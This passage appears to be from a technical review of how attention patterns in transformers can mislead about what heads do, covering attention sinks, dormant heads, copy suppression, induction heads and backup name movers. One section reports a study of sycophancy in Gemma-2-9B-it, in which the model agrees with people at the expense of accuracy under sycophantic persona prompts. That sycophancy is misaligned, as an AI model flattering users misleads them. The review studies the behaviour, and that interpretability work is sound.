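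Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. They noticed that heads with a clear function attend to the separator when that function doesn't apply. In a head they label 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs (the verb gets the most attention 86.8% of the time), while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Another possible explanation was that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read. In that case, the heads at the separator's own position should attend widely, but they gave more than 90% of their attention to the two separators.

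Clark and colleagues computed the gradient of BERT's loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator token becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. They took this to mean that attending more or less to the separator doesn't substantially change BERT's output.

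That conclusion is slightly too strong because the gradient treats each weight as if it could change independently. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head that attends less to the separator has to attend more to something else. In the example above, the gradient of the logit difference is 0.02 for the weight on the first token and 6 for the weight on IO, so the method would correctly identify the first token as nearly empty. Small gradients are good evidence that the separator supplies little, but they don't measure its effect as a gate.

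Many studies of BERT left out the special tokens and looked only at attention between words. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on the model, warns that this isn't justified if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs. For the head in the example, leaving out the first token and rescaling the rest would show 80% of the attention on IO. This correctly identifies the name that gets the most attention, but the head writes only about a tenth of what the rescaled pattern implies.

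### Weighting attention by what the head reads

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a simple correction, which is to measure the length of the whole vector that a head takes from a position, with the attention weight included:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = W_O\,(W_V\,x_j + b_V)$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the input vector after the head's value and output matrices transform it, and $b_V$ is a constant that BERT adds to its values. The result is called a norm-based score because a vector's norm is its length.

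They applied the norm-based score to 992 Wikipedia sequences from the data Clark's team used. The raw weights showed the same heavy attention to separators and punctuation as before, but the scores for these tokens were generally small. For the separator, the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attended to it more tended to produce shorter vectors from it. The correlation was −0.34 for the special token at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

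Correcting attention weights for vector length probably matters less for ordinary words. Across all tokens, the length of the transformed vector typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times the head's average, so a word with five times the weight of another would usually have the larger corrected score as well. However, common words tended to have shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its transformed vector, but only 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight.

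They also tried the score on a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word to the German word with the highest attention weight, then to the one with the highest norm-based score. The norm-based matches agreed better with human alignments, which suggests that the score can also help identify where a head gets useful content.

The norm-based score ignores direction, though. Suppose the first token in the worked example is "store" instead, and the head takes a vector of length 10 from it, as long as those it takes from the names. Suppose also that this vector raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally. With a weight of 0.90, "store" gets a norm-based score of 9, against 0.8 for IO and 0.2 for S, but it adds nothing to the logit difference. The head's total contribution is 0.360, almost the same as before. The heatmap is the same for both versions of the head, while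 the norm-based score correctly shows that only one takes a large vector from the first token. A researcher would still need the effect on the logits to see that this vector doesn't affect the choice between the two names.

Norm-based scores also come from ordinary runs of the model, and Kobayashi's team did not check them by removing parts of BERT. Another head's output can cancel a long vector, and a short vector can still change a later head's attention.

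### How a head becomes dormant

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied why training would produce heads that spend most of their attention on an empty token. They used a model with one layer and one head, trained on an artificial task. Each sequence begins with a start token followed by characters. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the one before that trigger. The MLP can learn the ordinary transitions, since they need no information from other positions, but copying requires the head.

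After training, the head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. The start token had the smallest value vector in the sequence. When Guo's team zeroed the head, the model's predictions after triggers became worse than random guessing, but its other predictions were unaffected. They call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

The head can't simply read nothing at the other positions, because its weights must sum to 1. Guo and colleagues argue that this leads to a feedback process during training:

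1. The start token's value vector is small, so moving weight to it reduces interference from the other characters. Training therefore raises its attention score.
2. Once most positions attend heavily to the start token, anything that varies in its value vector would disturb predictions at all of those positions. Training therefore shrinks the vector.
3. The process settles when the start token gets nearly the same high score from every position that isn't a trigger.

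In a simplified version of the model, the score provably grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time. In the experiment, the score kept growing and the value vector kept shrinking long after the model had almost solved the task. When the softmax was replaced with ReLU, whose weights needn't sum to 1, the model still learned the task but the sink didn't form. This directly supports the explanation, at least for the small model.

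They then looked for the same signs in a full-sized language model, OLMo-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. On the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", both the first token and the period became sinks. Their scores in layer 24 rose between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, while their value vectors shrank. In the finished model, the sink's scores varied little across 128 different final tokens. A nearly constant score acts as a fixed threshold, and the head begins to attend to another token when that token's score exceeds it. This evidence is weaker than that from the small model because it comes from one short input and from observing training without intervening in it.

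Whether a large model's head is dormant can depend on the kind of text. In Llama-2-7B, head 25 of layer 16 (L16H25) attends mainly to the sink on Wikipedia text, but not on code from GitHub. When Guo's team zeroed the head's output, the loss rose sharply on the code and hardly changed on the Wikipedia text. Similarly, a head with no effect on the indirect-object templates may be important on other text.

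The team chose this head because the conditions that activate it were unusually easy to describe, and they presented its attention on only three samples of each kind. The result shows that a head can switch between the two states, but not how many heads do so this cleanly. Zeroing the whole head also doesn't identify which code tokens it needs to read.

### How many heads are inactive?

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers can find idle heads by looking for attention to the first token, as Guo's explanation might suggest. It compared 12 scores for deciding whether a head is inactive on a given input, using 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Two scores measure the attention pattern, using either the average weight on the first token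 or how concentrated the weights are on a few tokens. Two measure the length of the value vectors, either at the first token or averaged over all tokens. Two measure the length of the head's output, either at the last token or averaged over all positions. The other six divide each of these scores by its average for the layer.

They then ran the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For each question, they zeroed every head whose score passed a threshold, which they varied to remove up to about 30% of the heads. They found the largest share they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The table shows six of the 14 models and the average for all 14.

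| Model | Heads removed using first-token attention | Heads removed using the best of the other 11 scores | Best score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% | average output length, relative to the layer |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.34% | 8.05% | first-token attention |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% | average output length, relative to the layer |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% | average output length, relative to the layer |
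| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.13% | 5.76% | average value length, relative to the layer |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% | first-token attention |
| Average of all 14 | 4.61% | 12.18% | |

The headline comparison of 12.18% with 4.61% somewhat favours the new scores, because it compares the best of eleven, chosen separately for each model, with a single score. But average output length relative to the layer was the best score for eight models and among the top three for 13. In those eight, it allowed 14.5% of heads to be removed on average, against 2.9% for first-token attention. So the size of a head's output is a better guide than first-token attention to whether the head is inactive, though first-token attention was slightly better in three models.

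Heads with small outputs are also mostly different heads from those with a strong sink. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score to select about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Apart from the layer-relative version of first-token attention, no other score shared more than 19% of its selected heads with first-token attention, compared with about 10% expected by chance. A head can produce a small output by spreading its attention over several tokens with small value vectors, which would not be visible in any single column of its heatmap.

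First-token attention did worst on the OLMo-2 models. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the threshold for average first-token weight that selected 15% of heads was 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on a test of physical common sense. A head that gives 8% of its attention to the first token hardly has a sink there. Perhaps this model's sinks on MMLU were at other tokens, as with the period in the earlier OLMo model. The corresponding thresholds for output length were much closer to each other, at 0.457 and 0.435.

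These results don't identify a fixed 12% of heads that a model could do without. The set of zeroed heads changed with every question, and some of them might matter for other kinds of text, as L16H25 shows. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a coarse measure, since zeroing a head can lower the probability of the right answer without changing which option the model ranks first. However, output length can't detect a head that writes a large vector with no effect on MMLU answers, so 12% may underestimate how many heads are irrelevant to the test.

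The share of heads that can be removed also seems to depend on more than the heads themselves. Sandoval-Segura's team report that fine-tuning hardly changed the distributions of head scores, yet the removable share rose from 8% in the original OLMo-2-7B to 19–21% in its three fine-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 17% to 11%. The models may differ in how well they tolerate losing similar heads.

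### Equal focus, unequal effects

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, found a clear mismatch between attention and effect in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from other rows with known answers. Each of its 18 layers has three heads that move information between groups of columns. The team tested the model on two artificial datasets, one with the target $y = a \cdot b + c$ and the other with the square of the sum of 50 numbers as its target.

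Each head's focus is measured by the entropy of its attention, scaled so that 0 means all the weight is on one group of columns and 1 means an even spread. On the multiplication dataset, Heads 0 and 2 in the first layer (layer 0) both had an entropy of 0.22. With the four groups in that dataset, a head would have about this entropy if it put 94% of its weight on one group and divided the rest evenly. Ablating Head 2 had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times that of any other head in any layer, but ablating Head 0 had almost no effect. The second dataset gave a similar result, with entropies of 0.22 for Head 0 and 0.24 for Head 2, and an effect of 0.066 from ablating Head 2.

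Head 1 also shows that a head can matter without being focused. Its entropy never fell below 0.61 in the layers measured on the multiplication dataset. Ablating it in layer 12 still had an effect of 0.016, which was small but larger than the effect of ablating the sharply focused Head 0 in the first layer.

Entropy only measures how concentrated the attention is, so two heads with the same entropy may attend to different columns. Gupta and colleagues leave plotting the attention weights to future work. They also don't report the size of Head 0's value vectors or output, which would help distinguish a head that reads from an empty position from one that writes something the model doesn't use. The largest effect in the study is under a tenth of a standard deviation, and the experiments cover only two synthetic datasets, so the result is best treated as a counterexample to using focused attention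 as a sign of importance.

### A shift in attention that changes nothing

Researchers often compare heads' attention on two kinds of prompt and treat the head whose attention changes most as the likely cause of the difference in behaviour. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a case where this inference seems to fail. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google chat model. They wrote 948 situations with some social pressure to agree and gave each to the model under four system prompts. Three described people who agree for different reasons (out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict), and the fourth described a balanced and honest person. They then examined 96 heads in six layers.

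Head 12 of layer 26 (L26H12) had the largest shift in attention under all three sycophantic personas compared with the neutral one. Jain and colleagues report that removing the head barely changed the model's output, and they conclude that the shift is a consequence of a state already present in the residual stream. Consistent with this, a simple classifier could identify the persona perfectly from the residual stream at layer 14, well before layer 26.

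That argument needs care, because every head's attention depends on the residual stream. The name movers in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" because of what the S-inhibition heads have written at END, and the name movers' attention still determines the answer. L26H12 would be different if it had no effect on later layers. Jain's team support the claim that it has none with ablations, but they didn't patch the residual stream before layer 26 or hold the head's attention at its neutral pattern. Their text mentions an ablation of several heads together and gives no separate number for L26H12, although their heatmaps of single-head ablations include it.

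Other heads in the study also had small effects, which makes the result for L26H12 less distinctive. Removing the ten highest-ranked heads had between 1.6% and 4.4% of the effect of removing a whole layer's output, depending on the persona. The researchers had expected two further heads, L30H13 and L30H15, to matter for particular personas, but ablating either one changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of less than 0.00025 (0 means two distributions are identical). For comparison, the largest value they list for a head in layer 22 is 0.018.

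Some of the shift in L26H12 may come from the wording of the prompts, because the four personas use different words and so give the head different tokens to attend to even before the model does anything sycophantic. Another head, L22H10, moved an extra 22% to 23% of its attention to the persona description under all three sycophantic prompts. Jain's team interpret this as a response to any sycophantic persona. They measured how ablation affected the next token, so they could have missed an effect that only builds up over a full reply.

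They also report the opposite case. Head 7 of layer 30 (L30H7) didn't stand out on any of their six measures of attention and output, including output length, but it was the head most specific to sycophancy in their ablations. Part of this evidence is doubtful. Their specificity ratio divides the effect of zeroing a head by the effect of replacing its output with its average, and they read a high ratio as a sign that the average can't stand in for the head. But a high ratio means that using the average did much less damage than zeroing, so the average was a fairly good substitute. Better evidence for L30H7 is that zeroing it disrupted the warm persona 2.34 times as much as it disrupted the other two personas on average. Output length worked well for finding heads to remove on MMLU, but a head with an unremarkable output can still matter more for one behaviour than for another.

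## Can attention show what a head moves, and from where?

Some heads attend strongly to a token but have almost no effect, and others have a large effect that differs from what their attention pattern suggests. When a heatmap shows a head at END with most of its weight on "Mary", it is natural to infer that the head copies "Mary" to END and raises that name's score. This inference assumes that the head promotes whatever it attends to, that it copies the token at that position and not some other property of the position, that the information originated there, and that a small weight moves little. Each of these assumptions fails for at least one head that researchers have studied closely.

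### Heads that lower the score of what they attend to

In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend from END to the indirect object, as the name movers do, but they lower its score. Wang and colleagues ran the OV test they had used on the name movers on these heads, with the sign of the OV matrix reversed. The name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. A heatmap can't show whether a head raises or lowers a token's score, because attention weights are never negative.

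Removing the two heads one at a time doesn't reveal much either. The circuit on its own has a logit difference of 3.10. This rises to 3.13 without head 11.10 and 3.27 without head 10.7, but to 4.07 without both.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what 10.7 does on ordinary text. They describe a process with three steps, using the beginning of "All's fair in love and war" as the example:

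1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. Head 10.7, at "and", attends back to the earlier "love", because its query there reflects the prediction.
3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves "war" more probable.

In the indirect-object task, the name movers carry out the first step by predicting "Mary". McDougall's team split the score that decides whether 10.7 attends to IO or S1 into contributions from earlier components, and the largest came from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. So 10.7 attends to "Mary" because the model is already about to answer "Mary", and its heatmap is not evidence of where the answer comes from. This also explains why 11.10 suppresses the prediction more when 10.7 is removed. Normally, 10.7 weakens the prediction first, which leaves 11.10 with less to respond to.

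Much of the evidence comes from the model's weights, without running it on any text. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated how 10.7 would change every logit if it attended only to that token:

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first layer's MLP, $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV matrix, and $W_U$ turns vectors into logits. Each column of the result represents an attended token and each row an output token, so the diagonal shows the head's effect on the token it attends to. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. On real text, when head 10.7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it lowered most in 78.24% of cases.

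They did the same for the QK circuit. Each row now stands for a token the model is predicting, and each column for a token the head could attend to. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token itself had the highest score in its row. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for $W_E$ and $W_U$, so head 10.7 might instead attend to earlier copies of the current token, as a duplicate-token head does. McDougall's team checked this by building the query from the current token instead of the predicted one, and the match was much weaker.

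Finally, they measured how much of the head they had explained. They kept only two things, the head's reading from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and the part of its output that lowered those same tokens. They replaced everything else with averages. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average KL divergence between the normal predictions and those of this reduced version, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the same quantity when the head's whole direct effect gives way to its average. The result was 76.9%.

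Some of the team's other checks make that figure less impressive. Keeping only one of the two parts recovered more than half of the effect for many other heads in layers 9 to 11, including heads that don't suppress copying, so zero is not the right baseline. The share explained was 45% when measured by the absolute change in the model's loss. The attention step is also less settled than the suppression step. When McDougall's team recomputed 10.7's attention using only the directions for the predicted tokens, they recovered 25% of the effect. Adding related words (such as plurals) and two fitted numbers for each token raised this to 61%. They don't know what the rest of the query contains.

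On the indirect-object task, head 10.7 works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads help the model avoid large losses when it is wrong by hedging its predictions. On web text, 10.7 lowers the loss on average, for instance by reducing the score of a third "Adobe" in a sentence about Adobe users and their Adobe passwords. Removing its direct effect also changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But McDougall's team found that the head worsened almost as many predictions as it improved, and they present overconfidence as only one of several theories about why the head forms.

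### One attended token, two opposite answers

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found the same two heads on a very different task. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", after which the model can either repeat the false answer, "Google", or recall the true one, "Apple". It favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts. They converted each head's output at the last token into logits and compared what it added for "Google" and for "Apple".

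Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers from the indirect-object circuit, were among those that most favoured "Google", along with backup name mover 10.10. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the factual answer, "Apple", and accounted for 33% and 37% of all the contributions in that direction. Both groups attended mainly to "Google". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered the score for "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other heads did, and hardly raised the score for "Apple". Someone looking for the head that recalls who made the iPhone would probably search for strong attention to "iPhone", and would miss the heads with the largest effect.

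Ortu's team then multiplied the attention from the last token to "Google" by five in these two heads. This raised the share of prompts on which the true answer scored higher than the false one from 4% to 50%. More attention to "Google" therefore made "Google" less likely. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. Removing 10.7 and 11.10 from GPT-2 small cut the share from 4.13% to 0.65%.

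Multiplying the weight by five is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its normal size. Ortu and colleagues did this after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same and the row added up to more than 1, which the model could never produce by itself. They also chose five from four candidate factors because it most often gave the factual answer.

In a replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) checked the 10,000 prompts that Ortu's team had used for GPT-2 small. Every prompt was supposed to involve a fact that the model completes correctly when nothing contradicts it, but only 5,179 did. Dotsinski's team built a cleaner set of 6,098 prompts and again found a few specialised heads that attend to the false answer, both in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-6.9B.

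The pattern weakened further from the original set-up. In Llama 3.1 8B, only head 27.20 stood out in favour of the false answer, and support for the true one was spread over several heads. Turning the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?") markedly lowered the false answer's logit. Scaling the attention didn't work for subjects that were rare in the original data, more than half of which was about vehicles or computers. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) similarly reports that the competing heads turned up again with other opening words and sentence structures, but that strengthening particular heads to get more factual answers may not work in general. So there is good evidence that heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logits of the tokens they attend to, but little reason to expect a matching pair in every model.

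### What the induction heads pass on

The sign of a head's effect doesn't show what the head copies. In "John and Mary went to the store, John", induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" (S2) to the token after the first "John" (S1+1). From the heatmap alone, a reader would conclude that the heads carry "and" to the second "John" to predict another "and", as induction heads normally would.

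In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use that output to steer the name movers away from the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the induction and duplicate-token heads, changing the position of the repeated name had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, and changing only the name had less than 8%. They compare this to a pointer, which gives the location of information instead of a copy of it.

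The duplicate-token heads support this reading. They attend from the second "John" (S2) to the first, and copying the name would add little, since "John" is already the token at S2. The model lacks information at S2 about the name having appeared before, and where.

However, the results don't fully support the word "pointer". Wang's team patched both classes of head together, so the 88% can't be credited to the induction heads alone. Both classes matter, since removing the four induction heads reduces the circuit's logit difference from 3.10 to 0.97, and removing the three duplicate-token heads reduces it to 0.60. A more serious problem is that the word at S1+1 changes whenever John's position does, so an induction head that copied "and" to S2 would also give later heads information about his position. That would fit the finding by Kissane's team that the signal is weaker with "alongside"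 in place of "and". The heatmap may therefore be a better guide to what the heads copy than to how later heads use it.

Whether a head helps or hurts the model's answer can depend on the path its output takes. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model find the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values. When Wang and colleagues patched the path into the S-inhibition heads' keys, the two heads appeared to push the model away from the right answer. Each head's attention weights at S2 are the same for both paths, so they can't show this difference.

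### Information that an earlier head put there

The S-inhibition heads attend to S2 and move information about S1, a position they hardly attend to. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a stranger case from Claude 3.5 Haiku in *HeadVis*, a paper on Anthropic's tool for browsing what a head attends to across a large collection of texts. One head in the middle layers attends mostly between the names of places, people and teams. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87.

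Luger's team had already noticed that this head tends to pick out whatever doesn't belong. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi and not to Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed they were all in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's weights fit this behaviour. The query for a country points away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is unrelated to the keys of cities elsewhere (+0.01). In the residual stream, before the head applies its query and key matrices, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (+0.17).

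None of this explains the "a". QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, provided the explanation. The largest contribution paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the text, and that head's OV circuit writes Zambian features. The information went from "chikumbuso" to "a", and the later head then compared it with "Ivory". The later head's heatmap shows only the second step, and the first can't be inferred from the word "a".

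They then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a" again:

| Name in place of "Ivory Coast" | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The low values for Zambia and Lusaka fit the idea that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together. The median for the other countries is well above them but less than a third of the original value. So something about Ivory Coast, beyond its being a country other than Zambia, must contribute to the 0.87.

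Claude reads from left to right, and "a" comes before the name that Luger's team swapped, so the vector at "a" was the same every time. The swaps therefore show what the head compares with the information at "a", but not how that information got there. A direct test would be to remove the earlier head's output at "a" and check whether the weight of 0.87 falls. Luger and colleagues report no such test, and they don't measure how the later head affects Claude's output. They consider this head only partly understood, since many of its strongest examples don't clearly fit the pattern and some have nothing to do with places.

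It is similarly uncertain where a model keeps a fact. Ortu's team converted the residual stream at each position into logits and found that, in GPT-2 small's early layers, the true answer was strongest at the subject ("iPhone"). Dotsinski and colleagues got the same result for that model. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the most important positions were those of the words "was developed by" in the first sentence. Those words don't identify a company, so a head that read "Apple" from them would appear on a heatmap to be attending to grammar.

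Sometimes a head does copy the token it attends to, and the attention pattern only fails to show why it attends there. Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and raises the score for a line break. It copies like an ordinary induction head, but it matches the two places by the vowel sound at the end of the line instead of by a repeated token.

### One task shows only part of a head's role

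HeadVis also provides evidence about how far a pattern on one task generalises. Earlier research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the width of a line of text had identified a head in an early layer that attends from one line break to the previous one. Luger's team looked at what this head does in general text and found two more behaviours:

- The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
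- The model also splits long words, and the head often attends from a later piece to an earlier one, as from "ability" back to "interpret".

These have no obvious connection to line width. The earlier description was accurate for line breaks, but those are only one of the head's three uses. To check that the head itself treats the three cases differently, Luger and colleagues took its query, key and output vectors for the strongest pairs of tokens and plotted them along the directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each plot. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of ideas rather than a test, because a direction with a lot of variation need not affect the attention score.

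When Luger's team tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attribution of individual scores had shown this limit.

The result was different for a second head, which earlier work had described as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples in general text were of this kind, and its vectors formed one continuous cloud with no clusters. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single, broader behaviour, attending to content that earlier layers have marked as relevant and copying it when the model is about to repeat it. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test against the rest.

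Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a similar case. The label "negative name mover" describes what it does to names in one kind of sentence, but its copy suppression applies to nearly the whole vocabulary. McDougall's team also tested heads on repeated random tokens, with no names or grammar. Head 10.7 lowered the score of the token an induction head would predict, and it did so more than any other head. The label was correct for the indirect-object task, but it gave no reason to expect this result.

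### Weak attention with a measurable effect

Researchers often look for a heatmap's darkest cells. In the indirect-object circuit, this would miss head 5.8, which gives S1+1 less than 0.1 of its attention from S2, though only the start token gets more. Wang and colleagues call 5.8 a fuzzy induction head and found it, along with 5.9 and 0.10, by path patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys. They suspect that the three heads strengthen the signal that the clearer induction and duplicate-token heads write.

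Head 5.8 contributes modestly, and 5.9, whose attention is spread over S1+1 and some tokens before S1, contributes more. With both negative name movers removed, the circuit's logit difference is 4.07. Removing 5.8 as well lowers it to 3.83, and removing 5.9 instead lowers it to 3.33, drops of about 7% and 21% of the full model's original logit difference. Wang's team looked for combinations in which each head would show an effect, so these percentages are favourable to the heads. But 5.8 also appears in three of the four sets of heads they list from the greedy search for gaps between the circuit and the full model.

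This evidence shows that a head with weak attention to S1+1 matters, but not that this attention is the reason. Wang's team patched the whole output of head 5.8 at S2, which includes any information the head moves from the positions that receive the other 90% of its attention. Blocking only its attention to S1+1 would test whether that attention matters.

A small model trained on number theory gives a more extreme but less certain mismatch. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 two-layer transformers to classify elliptic curves, which are equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, as rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many). The input was a sequence of 128 numbers $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, rescaled to similar sizes. For most primes $p$, $a_p$ depends on how many solutions the curve has modulo $p$. The numbers at prime positions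 determine those at composite positions. The models classified about 99% of new curves correctly.

An extra token at the start collects the information for the final decision, so its attention should show which positions matter. Konda compared this attention with patching in one representative model, copying the residual stream at one position from a clean run (a curve of rank 0) into a corrupted run (a curve of rank 1). The effects below are averages over 200 pairs, where 1 would mean a full switch to the clean answer.

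| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight in one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | under 0.01 |
| 17 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 has the largest patching effect but almost no attention, while position 11 has the most attention but isn't in the top ten for patching. Positions 9, 25 and 26, which aren't primes, are in the top ten despite negligible attention.

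The attention column covers only one of the four heads in the first layer, and another head may attend to position 31 more strongly. The effects are also small, with the largest at 3.4% of the gap between the two answers. Konda gives no margins of error for the ranking.

Konda's own account of the model gives a further reason for doubt. Several of the model's most important neurons compute something very close to the Mestre-Nagao sum, a formula for estimating the rank that gives each $a_p$ a weight proportional to $\log(p)/p$. That weight is 0.22 for 11 and 0.11 for 31. Even allowing for the fact that $a_p$ can be larger for larger primes, up to $2\sqrt{p}$, 11 should matter slightly more than 31. The formula therefore fits the attention weights on these two positions better than it fits the patching scores. Position 13 ranks high on all three measures.

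Across the 50 models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to primes than to composite numbers, as expected if the composite positions add no new information. Konda concludes that attention gives a correct coarse explanation but doesn't show which primes matter most.

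## When does patching mislead about a head?

When an attention pattern and a patching score disagree about a head, the patching score can be the misleading one, even though patching intervenes on the model and a heatmap only describes it. If a patch leaves the output unchanged, *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, gives the usual interpretation that the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". That is often right, but the output can also stay the same because another head takes over or because the head writes the same thing on both prompts. A large effect can also mislead if the intervention puts the model in a state that no real text would produce.

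### Backup name movers

GPT-2 small's three name mover heads copy the answer to the output in the indirect-object task, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Someone who ran only this experiment would wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

Wang's team then repeated their search for heads with a direct effect on the logits, this time with the name movers missing. Heads that had helped only slightly before were now the main contributors. The team kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. While the name movers are still in place, the eight heads behave as follows:

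| Backup heads | Attend from END to | Write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | mainly IO, like the name movers | the indirect object's name |
| 10.2, 11.9 | IO and S1 about equally | both names |
| 11.2 | S1 more than IO | mainly the subject's name |
| 9.7 | S2 | the subject's name |

Four of the eight backup heads look like name movers on an attention heatmap even when they contribute little. Wang and colleagues describe how the backups' direct effects change after the knockout but not how their attention does, so it isn't clear whether they begin to attend more to "Mary" or write more of what they already read.

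Of the two negative name movers, one lowered the logit difference less than before, and the other, 10.7, began to raise it. This fits the later finding that 10.7 suppresses whatever name the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so 10.7 has less to suppress. If the model predicts "John" more strongly, 10.7 may suppress that name instead, which would raise the logit difference.

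Wang's team also removed heads from the isolated circuit, in which every head outside the circuit gives its average output. Without the three name movers, the logit difference was 2.11, well below the complete circuit's 3.10. They then removed six of the backups one after another:

| Head removed next | Logit difference afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10.10 | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | 1.37 |
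| 11.2 | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | 0.81 |

Removing 11.2 caused the largest drop, although this head normally attends more to S1 and writes the subject's name. Either its behaviour changes once the other heads are gone, or its apparent importance depends on being removed fifth. The effect of removing name mover 9.6 also depends on order. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. A head's ablation score therefore depends partly on which other heads are still working.

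### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested other language models on factual recall and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout may still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2 small, but self-repair doesn't require it.

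McGrath's team also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If ablation weakens that prediction, these MLPs would lower its score by less, which could produce some repair without any backup. The team reports that ablating a layer usually affects only a few later layers, which should make it easier to find the source of the compensation.

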